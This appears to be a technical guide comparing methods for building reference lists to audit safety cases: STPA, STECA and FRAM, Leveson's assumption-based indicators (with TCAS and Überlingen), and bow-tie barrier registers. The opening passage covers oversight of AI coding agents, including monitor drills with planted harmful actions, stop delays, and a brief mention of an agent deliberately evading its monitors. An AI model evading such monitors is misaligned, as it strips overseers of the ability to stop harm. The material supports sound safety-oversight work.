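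| Item on the reference list | Source in the STPA | Candidate indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards match the current model | Hazard and first constraint | Agent sessions on a model version that the safeguard tests didn't cover: none in any week |
| If they don't match, the company strengthens them or restricts the model | Second constraint | Time from finding a mismatch to correcting it: at most 4 hours in every case in a quarter |
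| A reviewer learns of a harmful action in time | Feedback; delayed signal | Time from planted action to opened alert: at most 10 minutes in 95 of 100 drills |
| The reviewer can act without a long approval | Procedural delay | Time from opened alert to stop command: at most 2 minutes in 95 of 100 drills |
| The team contains the harm before it is hard to reverse | Late stop command | Time from planted action to containment: at most 15 minutes in 95 of 100 drills |

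The first indicator shows only that the tests are up to date. The safeguards could pass an easy test and still be too weak for the model, so it is worth also reporting the share of planted actions that the monitor catches.

The 15-minute limit should come from how quickly the harm becomes hard to reverse. For code, that might be the time between the agent submitting a change and other systems starting to use it. Carlucci and colleagues give a similar constraint for a related hazard, but it requires the delay in detection and intervention to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. An operator has to convert the speed into a time before anyone can check the constraint.

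Publishing figures like these in detail could expose weaknesses. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies publish aggregated or redacted versions and give the full data to a designated auditor in confidence.

### What STECA and FRAM added

Carlucci and colleagues also applied two companion methods to the same company. One of them, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), starts from a document that describes how a system should run. The analysts check whether every control loop in it has a controller, a command and feedback. Since AI developers publish no single such document, Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from developers' safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, and from the relevant laws.

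STECA produced about 50 points on which this description was incomplete or inconsistent. Some concern quantities, such as whether a 30-minute delay before review is acceptable given how fast an agent works. Others concern missing roles. For example, the published material describes a power to pause or restrict a model's use without naming who holds it. It also describes controls such as sandboxes (restricted environments in which the agent runs) without naming who writes and updates the rules they enforce. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that somebody inside a company may well do these jobs.

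If no named person has the authority to stop an agent, the stop may come too late. The STPA diagram is based on the assumption that an oversight team can stop an agent. Applying STECA could add another item to the list: "a named person on duty has the authority to pause the model".

Another STECA finding looks weaker. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the sources name an executive who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can cut it back. Yet their table lists restricting the scope of deployment among that executive's decisions.

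FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is a way of studying how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. It produced four patterns in which controls lose their effect although no single control fails:

- **Drift.** Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never caught anything and leave review rules unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them weaken the controls at once.
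- **A change of model.** The company upgrades the agent while the monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- **A saturated codebase.** The agent's code gradually fills the tests and examples that reviewers use to judge what is normal, so its biases become part of the standard.
- **Anchored review.** Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and end up confirming the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

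A change of model can open a gap overnight, but drift and saturation are slow, so an operator needs indicators to follow over months. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the volume of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandboxes. STPA can also produce items about drift, and Carlucci and colleagues' scenario types include staff who become used to warning signs. But FRAM makes it easier to see that several controls may be weakening together, which an analyst who examines one command at a time could miss.

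### Limits of the study

All three analyses rest on public documents about a generic company. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any of the hazards or patterns occurs in practice, and they chose not to rank them. The lack of data affects FRAM most, because FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job well, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

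According to the study, evaluations of the model alone would not have revealed its findings. That is plausible, since testing a model doesn't show who has to approve a stop command. But the study didn't compare its results with a company's safety case, so it doesn't show how many omissions an STPA would find in one.

They also took much of their description of the company from developers' risk reports, including Anthropic's. Those reports contain the developers' own safety arguments, so the analysis would not be a fully independent reference for checking one of them. It could still reveal a control loop with no feedback, because the check for feedback comes from control theory, not from the reports. It would be less likely to reveal a control or a team that the reports leave out. A developer using STPA as a reference should redraw the diagram from its own systems and staff.

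### How much work it takes

Google is the best-documented user of STPA for software. In its pilot study, described by Falzone and Thomas in 2021, two engineers worked part-time for five months. Mylius reports that they found defects whose discovery at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". People involved in the work made that judgement with hindsight, but the pilot gives a reasonable idea of the effort a first attempt takes.

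Later analyses seem to have been quicker. The 2024 article in USENIX puts the effort at "engineer-weeks" for each analysis and reports hundreds of scenarios across some of Google's most complex systems. *STPA for program management* (2025) describes a smaller analysis, of a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, or around 50 person-hours. None of these figures includes comparing the results with a safety case.

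Expertise may be harder to find than time. Holthaus reports that Google's first workshop on control structures was too short for people to learn the right level of detail. Most participants in a later three-day workshop on the whole method liked it but didn't go on to analyse their own systems. When Holthaus wrote, Google was still building a self-serve version with recorded lessons and templates, hoping staff would use it to start before an expert joined them. An operator planning its first reference analysis should probably budget for an experienced STPA analyst, as well as the time of the engineers and operators who must explain the system.

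### Common faults in an STPA reference

The most damaging fault is to copy the control structure from the safety case. Analysts may do this because a safety case often contains a tidy account of who does what. If the safety case includes an oversight team that can stop the agent but omits the manager who has to approve the stop, the copied diagram will omit the manager as well. The analysts can then apply all four steps correctly and still miss the approval delay. A reviewer can test for this by picking a few arrows in the diagram and asking where each came from. Good sources include system logs, interviews and access permissions. If all the arrows came from the safety case, the analysts should redraw the diagram.

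A diagram from the company's own procedures can be wrong in a similar way, since an arrow shows only that somebody intended a command or report to pass between two parties. For each important arrow, the analysts should ask when someone last sent that command or report and what happened. A stop command that nobody has ever tried should go on the reference list as an untested control.

Software teams sometimes start from a dataflow diagram, which shows data moving between programs but not which program controls which. Holthaus gives an example with 33 boxes in which it is hard to know where to begin. A typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes. Too little detail is also a problem. If a single box marked "oversight" contains the monitor, the reviewer and the manager, the diagram doesn't show the delays between them.

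The finished list can also include the same control or condition several times. The eight hazards in the coding-agent study have 24 constraints, and many of these reappear in different words among the unsafe control actions and scenarios. If all of them went on the reference list, one good indicator for the late stop might cover five lines and raise reference coverage without making anyone safer. It is better to give each control or condition one line and note beside it the hazards, commands and scenarios it came from.

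## Using Leveson's assumption-based leading indicators as the reference

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, argues that accidents happen when the assumptions behind a safety design are wrong from the start or become wrong later, so operators should monitor those assumptions. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has failed or become dangerously weak.

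One of her examples is the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which released a toxic gas in 1984. The plant's safety depended partly on refrigeration to keep a reactive chemical cool. When staff turned the refrigeration off, most likely to save money, they also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, which removed the chance of an early warning. Anyone counting indicators would still have found an alarm in place, but a record of the hours without refrigeration would have revealed the problem.

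Leveson contrasts this approach with general indicators such as maintenance backlogs. In an earlier version of the proposal, *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* (Leveson, 2013), she says that decades of work on general indicators had brought little progress, perhaps because no single set works across a whole industry. Assumptions differ between designs, so analysts have to build a separate reference list for each system.

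### RAND's assumption-based planning

Leveson took the idea and several terms from assumption-based planning, which the research institute RAND developed for the US Army in the late 1980s. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts from an existing plan instead. Planners list the plan's assumptions and pick out those that could plausibly fail within the planning period. They then decide how to watch each one, keep it true and prepare for its failure. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly if it failed.

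In a 2002 book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the terms with a plan for a dinner date. Repairing an unreliable car beforehand is a shaping action, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action, because it helps if the first car breaks down anyway. If the couple hope to eat outside, a forecast of rain is a signpost.

Leveson applies these terms to safety and adds assumption checking. For the cone-finding function, they might mean the following:

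- **Shaping actions** keep an assumption true. The software refuses to start the function on any road except a motorway.
- **Hedging actions** prepare for an assumption to fail. If dirt blocks the camera, the car slows down and hands control to the driver.
- **Signposts** are foreseeable changes that trigger a review. A road authority announces a new design of cone.
- **Assumption checking** looks for failures during operation, including ones nobody planned for. Inspectors examine a sample of customers' cars each year for cameras at the wrong angle.

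Shaping and hedging actions are controls and belong on the reference list as controls. Signposts and checks are more likely to suggest indicators.

### Six questions to ask about an argument

Leveson divides safety-critical assumptions into six classes, and an auditor can turn each class into a question. The invented examples below again concern the cone-finding function.

| Class of assumption | Audit question | Assumption it might uncover |
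|---|---|---|
| Hazards and their causes | What could create a new hazard, or a new route to a known one? | The position of a detected cone always reaches the steering software in time |
| Effectiveness of controls | What must stay true for each control to work? | Drivers can take over within the time the car allows |
| Operation and surroundings | Who uses the system, where, and how might their habits change? | Drivers keep watching the road after months without a problem |
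| Development | Which tools, suppliers and methods did the developers trust, and who checked them? | The people who labelled the training images marked half-hidden cones too |
| Organisation and society | Who else has to act for the system to stay safe, and who would notice if they stopped? | Repair workshops report camera changes to the carmaker |
| Risk assessment | Which hazards did the engineers set aside, and what would change their minds? | Road crews rarely move cones while traffic is passing |

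The auditor should first put these questions to the designers, operators and design records, and only then look for the answers in the argument.

Many design records don't give the reasons for each decision, though good ones do. Dewar and colleagues say that unwritten assumptions are the hardest to find and probably the most useful. They suggest asking what would have to be true for each choice in a plan to be right. In the invented safety case, for example, the network finds cones within 60 metres. A car covers that distance in 2.7 seconds at 80 km/h, but in about 2.2 seconds at 100 km/h. Whether 60 metres is enough therefore depends on how fast people drive through construction sites, but speed doesn't appear in any of that safety case's five rows.

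Leveson and Thomas suggest other places to look for assumptions, including numbers in requirements, operating procedures that compensate for a hazard the design couldn't remove, and known limitations. For instance, one aircraft device may stop working for up to 20 seconds if a pilot runs its self-test in flight, so its designers assumed that pilots would rarely run it then.

Dewar also recommends showing the finished list to somebody new, with a note that these are all the important assumptions the planners could think of. The newcomer may add one that seems too obvious to mention. For a reference list, this person should not have worked on the safety case.

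### Why arguments leave out assumptions about people and judgements

A safety case is usually an argument about a product, so it tends to cover technical assumptions better than assumptions about development, organisations and risk assessment.

Development assumptions are easy to overlook because they concern the writers' own work or that of their colleagues. The writers may cite a test result as evidence without stating their belief that the test is still valid. Long before the Challenger disaster of 1986, engineers had shown that the Space Shuttle's O-ring seals were not independent, so one was not a reliable backup for another. According to Leveson, nobody recorded this in the database at the NASA centre that made the launch decision.

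Organisational assumptions often depend on people in another department or company, and some are awkward to write down. Dewar and colleagues distinguish assumptions that planners haven't recognised from those they have suppressed. Their example of a suppressed assumption is that the United States would still have a separate army in 15 years. The equivalent in a safety case might be that managers will not overrule the safety team when a product is late.

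For example, after losing the Shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA set up an independent technical authority to keep safety decisions separate from cost and schedule. Leveson pointed out that if the authority's reviews took too long, engineers might work around it, so a rise in review times would be a useful warning. Leveson and Thomas later reported that the US Government Accountability Office had documented a gradual loss of the authority's independence.

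Risk-assessment assumptions disappear for a simpler reason. Before anyone writes the safety argument, engineers may drop a hazard they judge too unlikely to matter. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company whose engineers decided in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert. The catalyst's composition and manufacture later changed, and it was involved in two explosions at the company's plants. Engineers designing a new plant still treated it as inert and left it out of the risk assessment. The new plant later had a serious accident involving the catalyst.

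### Two assumptions behind TCAS

Most airliners carry the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a backup to air traffic control. It uses signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft to calculate which of them might collide with the aircraft carrying it. A "traffic advisory" shows the crew where another aircraft is. If the danger grows, the system issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. Leveson helped certify the second version, TCAS II, and recorded the assumptions behind its design.

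One requirement is that TCAS work with up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The designers assumed that traffic might become this dense by 1990 and would get no denser for the next 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on this figure. The assumption covered traffic only until about 2010, so anyone relying on the figure now needs a newer justification for it. Leveson and Thomas suggest denser traffic or closer spacing between aircraft as signposts for a review.

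The designers also assumed that all aircraft have working transponders. TCAS does not display aircraft without one or tell the crew how to avoid them. Whether the assumption holds depends mainly on each country's airspace rules and how well the authorities enforce them.

An argument about the device alone would probably contain both assumptions, because engineers can't specify its capacity without a traffic density or explain how it detects aircraft without mentioning transponders. But the manufacturer doesn't control the airspace and may have no data on either, so the assumptions are more likely to go unmonitored than to be left out of the argument.

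### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same height over southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued resolution advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided near Überlingen 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

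The official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), found no evidence of a TCAS malfunction in either aircraft. They were closing at about 710 knots, well below the 1,200 knots that TCAS has to handle, and the controller had only three aircraft to deal with. Indicators of the device's performance would have looked normal. The assumptions that failed concerned the people and equipment around it:

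| Assumption | Would an argument about TCAS alone contain it? |
|---|---|
| Two controllers are on duty | No, because this is a matter for the control centre |
| Airlines train crews to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicts with it | Possibly as a condition of use, but probably without evidence that each airline does so |
| Crews follow TCAS when this happens | Probably, because the device can't prevent a collision if crews ignore it |
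| The crew's radio report tells the controller about the advisory in time | Probably, because the designers had no practical way to send advisories to the ground automatically |
| The controller has a working conflict alert, or knows that it is off | No, because the alert is part of the control centre's equipment |

The schedule provided two controllers at night, but one had gone to rest. Managers had known about this practice for years and tolerated it. A count of the nights with only one controller at the screens would have shown that the schedule no longer worked as a shaping action.

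The training assumption failed in a less obvious way. Leveson writes that for a long time the airline had not trained its pilots to put TCAS first. According to BFU, however, the Tupolev's pilots had completed an approved TCAS course, but without simulator practice. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a resolution advisory, yet it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The Boeing's operator did use simulators, but its exercises didn't include a conflict between TCAS and a controller. An indicator such as "pilots who have completed a TCAS course" would have been 100% for both crews.

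FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, quotes the investigators' view that the system's philosophy allows pilots only one procedure after a resolution advisory, which is to follow it. Leveson says it is unknown whether pilots had ignored advisories in similar conflicts before, because nobody checked. Airlines could check by comparing advisories with recorded flight data. Someone drawing indicators from an argument that includes only the claim "crews follow advisories" could easily miss the need for this check, because the claim doesn't mention what crews do when a controller has just told them the opposite.

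The controller also had poor information. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the advisory, partly because the radio frequency was busy, and the controller didn't hear them. Leveson says maintenance had disabled the controller's audible conflict alert. According to BFU, it disabled the visual alert instead, which would have given about two and a half minutes' warning, and the controller didn't know it was off. The audible alert did sound, 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room heard it.

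A team could exclude all of this by limiting its scope to the device, and the missing assumptions would not count as omissions. That may be reasonable for a manufacturer. But somebody still has to check how the device, the airlines and the control centres work together, and at Überlingen no single organisation ran all three.

### Vulnerability or likelihood

Leveson thinks estimates of likelihood are too unreliable to justify dropping a hazard, especially when the estimates depend on software or human decisions. The estimate for one kind of battery failure on the Boeing 787 was once in 10 million flight hours, but two failures occurred in the first 52,000 hours. Engineers often use such estimates to decide which hazards deserve attention, and they tend to make them early, before anyone has worked out how the hazard could arise.

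Leveson asks instead whether an assumption is vulnerable, meaning that it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. The answer is yes or no, and a vulnerable assumption stays under consideration. Under this rule, the battery failure would have stayed under consideration whether the true rate was one in 10 million hours or one in 26,000.

Leveson accepts that plausibility may be a proxy for likelihood, but argues that people are less likely to misjudge a yes-or-no question than a figure such as 3.5 in 10 million. However, she isn't entirely consistent about which assumptions count as plausible. She says that analysts should consider any assumption whose chance of failing isn't zero, yet she treats a meteorite hitting an aircraft as impossible for practical purposes. Two teams could easily disagree about less extreme cases.

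Leveson's appeal to accidents also has a weakness. She has helped investigate many accidents involving hazards that engineers had dismissed as not credible. But investigators see only the dismissed hazards that led to accidents, so they can't tell how many hazards engineers were right to dismiss.

Even so, vulnerability seems a better test than likelihood for choosing which assumptions go on the reference list. An assumption that seems unlikely to fail adds only one line and a little work, and dropping it may hide the kind of omission the analysts are looking for. Likelihood becomes more useful later, when the operator has to decide which indicators to build first.

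### Does the list become too long?

Keeping every assumption that could plausibly fail will produce a long list. Dewar and colleagues set no firm limit, but say that 2,000 important assumptions are clearly too many. If planners have to shorten the list of vulnerable assumptions, Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking them by risk, which is roughly importance multiplied by the probability of failure, and dropping the lowest. This ranking requires the probability estimates that Leveson wants to avoid. Dewar and colleagues are reluctant to drop assumptions this way because unlikely events can still happen, as when the military threat in Europe disappeared after planners had thought that unlikely. Dewar and colleagues also want the organisation's leaders to take part in any cuts, so that planners don't quietly remove options.

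Leveson replies that engineers already consider most of these assumptions during development and only need to write them down. Few of them need constant attention. If a shaping or hedging action deals with an assumption, it may be enough to check occasionally that the action still works. If an assumption can fail only after a particular change, the check can wait until a signpost shows that the change has occurred.

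She supports this with figures from the Space Shuttle programme. An analysis of NASA's independent technical authority, using an early version of her approach, identified 250 potential risks, most of which didn't need continual assessment. The Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month at the time, and according to Leveson, none of the metrics collected before the Columbia accident had helped to predict it.

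The figures suggest that the workload is manageable, but the numbers of risks and metrics aren't directly comparable. One risk may need several metrics. The 250 risks came from an analysis of a management structure, while the metrics covered the Shuttle programme, so a full list of risks that included the vehicle would be longer. The figures also don't show that tracking the 250 risks would have predicted an accident.

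For a single comparison with a safety case, 250 lines are manageable and would take about 42 hours at ten minutes a line. The greater danger is that the operator decides a shaping action has dealt with an assumption and stops checking the action, as happened with the staffing schedule in Zurich.

### Later uses and evidence

*A Systems Engineering Approach to Safety Performance Indicators and Accident Causality*, a 2018 presentation by Thomas and Malmquist, applies the approach to airlines. One assumption is that the two pilots' flight directors, which show them how to steer, will be off at the same time. If one stays on, the pilot flying may wrongly believe the automatic throttle is maintaining speed, and raise the nose when the aircraft is already flying too slowly. The indicator compares the two flight directors' states in recorded flight data. Another assumption is that maintenance technicians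 override a warning only when the parts catalogue is out of date, which an airline can check by comparing overrides with catalogue updates.

Thomas and Malmquist say that the method was quick, revealed hidden assumptions and unreported incidents, and covered more than other approaches, but they give no figures. Dewar makes a more modest claim for RAND's version, that a typical application finds at least one or two unwritten assumptions that are both important and vulnerable. In late 2000, for example, RAND's analysts noticed that a manufacturer's plans relied on continued economic growth. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so. Dewar also expects the method to add little in a stable world, where plans depend on fewer uncertain assumptions.

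Most of this evidence comes from people who helped develop the methods. Leveson says that recording the assumptions behind TCAS didn't take an unreasonable effort, but calls this experience anecdotal and asks for more careful evaluation. A related method, EWaSAP, has been tried at a water-treatment plant. The Überlingen accident is a vivid example but a weak test, because Leveson selected the failed assumptions after investigators had explained the accident. In a better test, analysts would write and date their list before any incidents occurred, then count how many of the assumptions behind later incidents were on it.

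## Using a bow-tie barrier register as the reference

Assumptions are hard to collect if the designers have left and nobody recorded their reasons. A barrier register starts from the equipment, people and procedures that a site already relies on to prevent or limit an accident, which are easier to find. Analysts first arrange these in a bow-tie diagram, then copy the diagram into a table with a row for each barrier.

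### The diagram from left to right

Bow-tie analysis and STPA use the word "hazard" differently. In a bow-tie diagram for a petrol storage depot, the hazard is the petrol in the tank, a dangerous thing that the depot needs for its business. The "top event", at the centre of the diagram, occurs when the depot loses control of the petrol and it escapes. A hazard in STPA is closer to the top event, so a team comparing a bow-tie register with an STPA hazard list has to translate between the two.

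Threats, such as a delivery larger than the space left in the tank, go on the left. Consequences, such as a fire, go on the right. Prevention barriers go between the threats and the top event, for example an automatic trip that shuts off the flow when the level gets too high. Recovery barriers go between the top event and the consequences, for example a wall around the tank that holds the spilled petrol.

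Each barrier can also have degradation factors, which weaken it, and degradation controls against them. For example, a technician may put the trip back into service wrongly after testing it, and a written test procedure makes this less likely. Fiorentini and Marmo (2018), in *Sound Barriers Management in Process Safety*, give the example of a power cut that stops the pumps of a firefighting system, with a diesel generator as the control.

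Beginners often enter a barrier's failure, such as "the trip fails", as a threat. Fiorentini and Marmo count this among the main reasons that bow-ties go wrong, because the diagram then shows the failure as something that simply happens, and nobody looks for its cause. The threat here is the oversized delivery, and anything that might stop the trip from working is a degradation factor.

### What counts as a barrier

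The main guidance is *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), a book by two industry bodies, the Energy Institute and CCPS, which covers chemical process safety. CCPS calls it a "concept book", a label it uses for techniques on which the industry has not yet reached a consensus. Several people who worked on the book summarise its rules in a conference paper with the same name.

In that paper, Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018), in *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, show a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 prevention barriers and 32 on the other side. They think such numbers give managers a false sense of security. Under the book's rule, a barrier has to be effective, independent and auditable:

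- An effective prevention barrier can stop the threat from causing the top event without help from any other barrier. A recovery barrier has to reduce the consequences significantly.
- An independent barrier doesn't rely on the other barriers on its path, and the threat can't disable it.
- An auditable barrier is one whose performance somebody can check.

Applying the rule usually leaves one to five barriers on each threat's path. An active barrier must also be able to detect a problem, decide what to do and act. An emergency valve alone isn't a barrier, because it needs a sensor and a controller to make it close. Gas detection alone isn't one either, because it doesn't act on the gas it detects. This test doesn't apply to passive barriers, such as the wall around the tank.

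Training, audits and inspections don't meet the rule either, although many barriers depend on them. Johnson and colleagues mostly leave them to the site's safety management system, because adding them to every barrier would clutter the diagram. Clutter matters less in a table, so a reference list should include them as degradation controls. If an auditor deletes everything that isn't a full barrier, the check will miss some of the omissions it is meant to find.

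### From diagram to register

The table below shows one row of a register, with its fields listed vertically, for Denney and Pai's taxiing aircraft. The aircraft's perception failover is meant to disengage the neural network if the aircraft strays too far, or for too long, from its intended position. The owner, degradation control, condition and date are invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Barrier | Disengage the network when its guidance is unreliable |
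| Path | From obscured centreline markings to an aircraft too far from the centreline |
| Detect, decide, act | Position monitor; failover logic; switch that disengages the network |
| Owner | Head of flight software |
| Performance requirement | Disengage within the distance and time in the original specification |
| Degradation factor | Operators allow a longer distance to free the runway sooner |
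| Degradation control | The safety team approves every change to the distance |
| Condition and date | Partially effective, 3 March |
| Argument element | Claim that perception failover is operational and effective |
| Indicator | Failed disengagements in taxi operations at dusk on a wet runway |

The last two columns are for the audit and should stay empty until the analysts have finished and dated the rest. *Implementing bowtie into safety management systems*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), recommends much the same links, advising companies to connect each control to an accountable person and to safety performance indicators. CAA guidance also says that companies can do this in a spreadsheet or on paper, without special software.

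Johnson and colleagues suggest five entries for the condition column: effective, partially effective, not effective, no data, and deactivated. They advise against numerical scores, because scoring takes a lot of time and people can learn to game it. They are also wary of live dashboards, where a barrier may look healthy because of a reading entered months or years ago, so the date matters. "No data" may be the most useful entry for this audit, because it usually means the barrier has no working indicator.

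A barrier that appears on several paths should have only one row in the register. *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, by Denney, Pai and Whiteside, uses the example of a NASA safety case, accepted by the US Federal Aviation Administration, for flying small drones beyond their pilots' sight. Ground-based radar surveillance appears in two of its bow-ties. Giving it two rows would count the same radar twice and make it harder to see that losing the radar weakens several paths at once.

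If the register includes probabilities, its columns need exact headings. In the drone paper, a barrier's "integrity" is the likelihood that something compromises it dangerously, while in the taxiing paper it is the probability that the barrier works. An integrity of 0.75 would therefore be alarming in the first paper but fairly reassuring in the second.

Johnson and colleagues suggest starting with two or three bow-ties and expect a large refinery or chemical plant to need 20 to 30.

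### Auditing the argument

For every barrier and degradation control in the register, the auditor checks whether any claim in the argument relies on it and whether an indicator tracks it.

Denney and Pai's argument follows their own diagram step by step, so the diagram would be a poor reference for checking it. Suppose instead that the airport's maintenance staff have kept their own register for years. The last three items and all the answers about indicators are invented.

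| Item on the register | Does the argument credit it? | Does an indicator track it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitoring | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| Controller failover | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| Redundancy | Yes | No | Monitoring gap |
| Perception failover | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| Emergency braking | Yes | No | Monitoring gap |
| A mechanic checks the camera's angle after every refit | No | No | Omission |
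| A second mechanic signs off the camera check | No | No | Omission |
| Ground crew clean the centreline markings each afternoon | No | Yes, in the cleaning log | Omission with an indicator |

Controls like the last three are typical finds. People on site add them after the engineers have finished the argument, or have always done them without thinking of them as safety measures. These controls work, but leaving them out of the argument makes them easier to cut, because a manager who wants to save money will find no document showing that safety depends on, for example, an afternoon's cleaning.

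The argument may also depend on such a control without anyone knowing. Denney and Pai assume that obscured markings occur in 5% of taxi operations in the conditions they study. If an airport measured that figure while its ground crew cleaned the markings every day, the figure would be too low once the cleaning stopped.

The auditor should also read the register's condition column. If the argument credits a barrier that the register lists as deactivated, the claim is false, and somebody should act on it without waiting for the rest of the comparison. This discrepancy is not an omission, and it may not be a monitoring gap either.

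### How much risk an untracked barrier can hide

The calculation behind Denney and Pai's figures for practical drift shows why each barrier needs its own indicator.

Before the aircraft enters service, the perception failover succeeds in 24 of 32 flight tests and fails in 8. Denney and Pai don't treat its true probability of success, p, as known. They describe it with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose two parameters act here as counts of successes and failures:

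p ~ Beta(24, 8), with a mean of 24 ÷ 32 = 0.75

After operators delay the disengagement, the failover fails in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations. With a beta distribution, Bayes' theorem reduces to adding the new counts to the old ones:

p ~ Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 30 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.714

A late disengagement counts as a failure here even though the operators now permit it. Denney and Pai insist on keeping the original definition. If the airport changed it to match the new practice, the indicator would show nothing wrong.

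The combined estimate falls only to 0.714, despite a success rate of 60% in service, because the 32 earlier tests outweigh the 10 new operations. Those tests took place before the operators changed the barrier, so they probably should not still count in full. It would be better for an operator to report the recent rate next to the combined estimate.

Denney and Pai also use the four failures to update the estimated frequency of obscured markings, since the failover would not have been needed if the markings had been clear. The estimate rises from 10 in 200 to 14 in 210, or from 0.05 to 0.0667. With both changes, the estimated probability of an overrun rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000, or by a factor of 1.49.

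Most of this increase comes from the markings. The frequency of obscured markings rises by a third, while the failover's probability of failure rises by about a seventh, from 0.25 to 0.286. The two increases multiply, so the path from obscured markings becomes about 1.52 times as risky. The ratio for the whole diagram is slightly lower because it includes the path from a controller malfunction, which hasn't changed.

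The two updates also treat the ten operations differently. The first counts the six operations without a failure as six successful disengagements. The second assumes that the markings were obscured only four times, so the failover may not have been needed in the other six. Four failures in four attempts would reduce the failover's estimated reliability to 24 in 36, or 0.667, and make the path about 1.78 times as risky as before. An indicator for a barrier therefore has to record how often the barrier was needed as well as how often it failed.

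Next, the operators relax emergency braking, the only barrier after the top event in this part of the diagram. Its estimated reliability falls to about 0.96, and the probability of an overrun rises to about 2.4 in 10,000. This breaches the target level of safety, although there may have been no overruns.

At 0.96, braking still looks far more reliable than perception failover at 0.714. If nothing else in the calculation changed, Denney and Pai's figures imply that braking started at about 0.996, so both barriers would have lost about 3.6 percentage points. That loss increases perception failover's failures by a seventh, but it raises braking's from about 4 to 40 per 1,000 uses and increases the risk of an overrun tenfold. Anyone who ranks barriers by reliability or by points lost could easily overlook that the change in braking is more dangerous.

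If a barrier has no indicator, its estimate keeps its value from before the aircraft entered service. The operator would then see one of the following figures after both changes. The third is calculated here from Denney and Pai's numbers.

| Barriers with an indicator | Estimated overruns per 100,000 taxi operations |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.6 |
| Perception failover only | 2.4 |
| Emergency braking only | About 16 |
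| Both | 24 |

An operator who tracks only perception failover would see a modest increase within the same risk category and might reasonably carry on, even though the risk was ten times the estimate. Counting overruns wouldn't help for a long time, because at a rate of 24 in 100,000, an airport has about a 79% chance of seeing none in its first 1,000 taxi operations under these conditions.

Counting braking failures would also be slow, because the same figures imply that the aircraft needs emergency braking only about 6 times in 1,000 operations. It would be quicker to measure how long the system waits before braking, which is what the operators changed.

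### Interactions and slow drift

The calculation takes one path at a time and treats the barriers on it as if each worked or failed independently. Leveson (2026) objects to this way of thinking about accidents in general, and in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* lists bow-ties among the tools that rely on outdated assumptions about causes. Leveson accepts that chains of failures explain some accidents, but argues that they don't explain those in which every part works as designed.

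Leveson's example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic device closed the route to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices and the reactor exploded. According to Leveson, none of the protective equipment had failed.

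A register would have listed the device that closed the route as a barrier in good condition against liquid in the flare. Its effect on the gas belonged to a different path. An analyst who had noticed the conflict could have entered it as a degradation factor for pressure relief, but drawing the paths separately does not make the conflict easy to notice.

The accident also had a slow cause, an unnoticed catalyst change of the kind Leveson and Thomas describe. Nobody had repeated Shell's original test with ethylbenzene as the catalyst's composition changed. A gradual change like this is hard to show on a bow-tie, which needs a definite threat on the left, and the usual guidance makes the problem worse. Fiorentini and Marmo say that threats must be credible, since incredible ones inflate the estimated frequency of the top event. Everyone at Moerdijk believed that a runaway reaction was impossible,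 so this rule would probably have kept it off the diagram. Fiorentini and Marmo recognise that real threats could be excluded and want only senior analysts to judge credibility, but experience would not have helped much at Moerdijk, where the experts shared the mistake. A reference list is safer if it keeps rejected threats in a separate table with the reason for each rejection.

Several people involved in the CCPS and Energy Institute book have answered the objection. In *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method*, Krishna, McGrath and colleagues say the method doesn't need to assume a linear chain. They regard a bow-tie as a summary of the controls an organisation relies on, whatever the causal mechanism. To cover people and management, they propose adding levels beneath the main diagram to show what supports each degradation control, down to recruitment and the involvement of senior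 managers.

This is a good defence of the register as an inventory, since the camera check belongs on the list whatever theory of accidents one holds. It is a weaker defence of bow-ties as a way of discovering hazards, because a summary of existing controls can't include controls that nobody has thought of.

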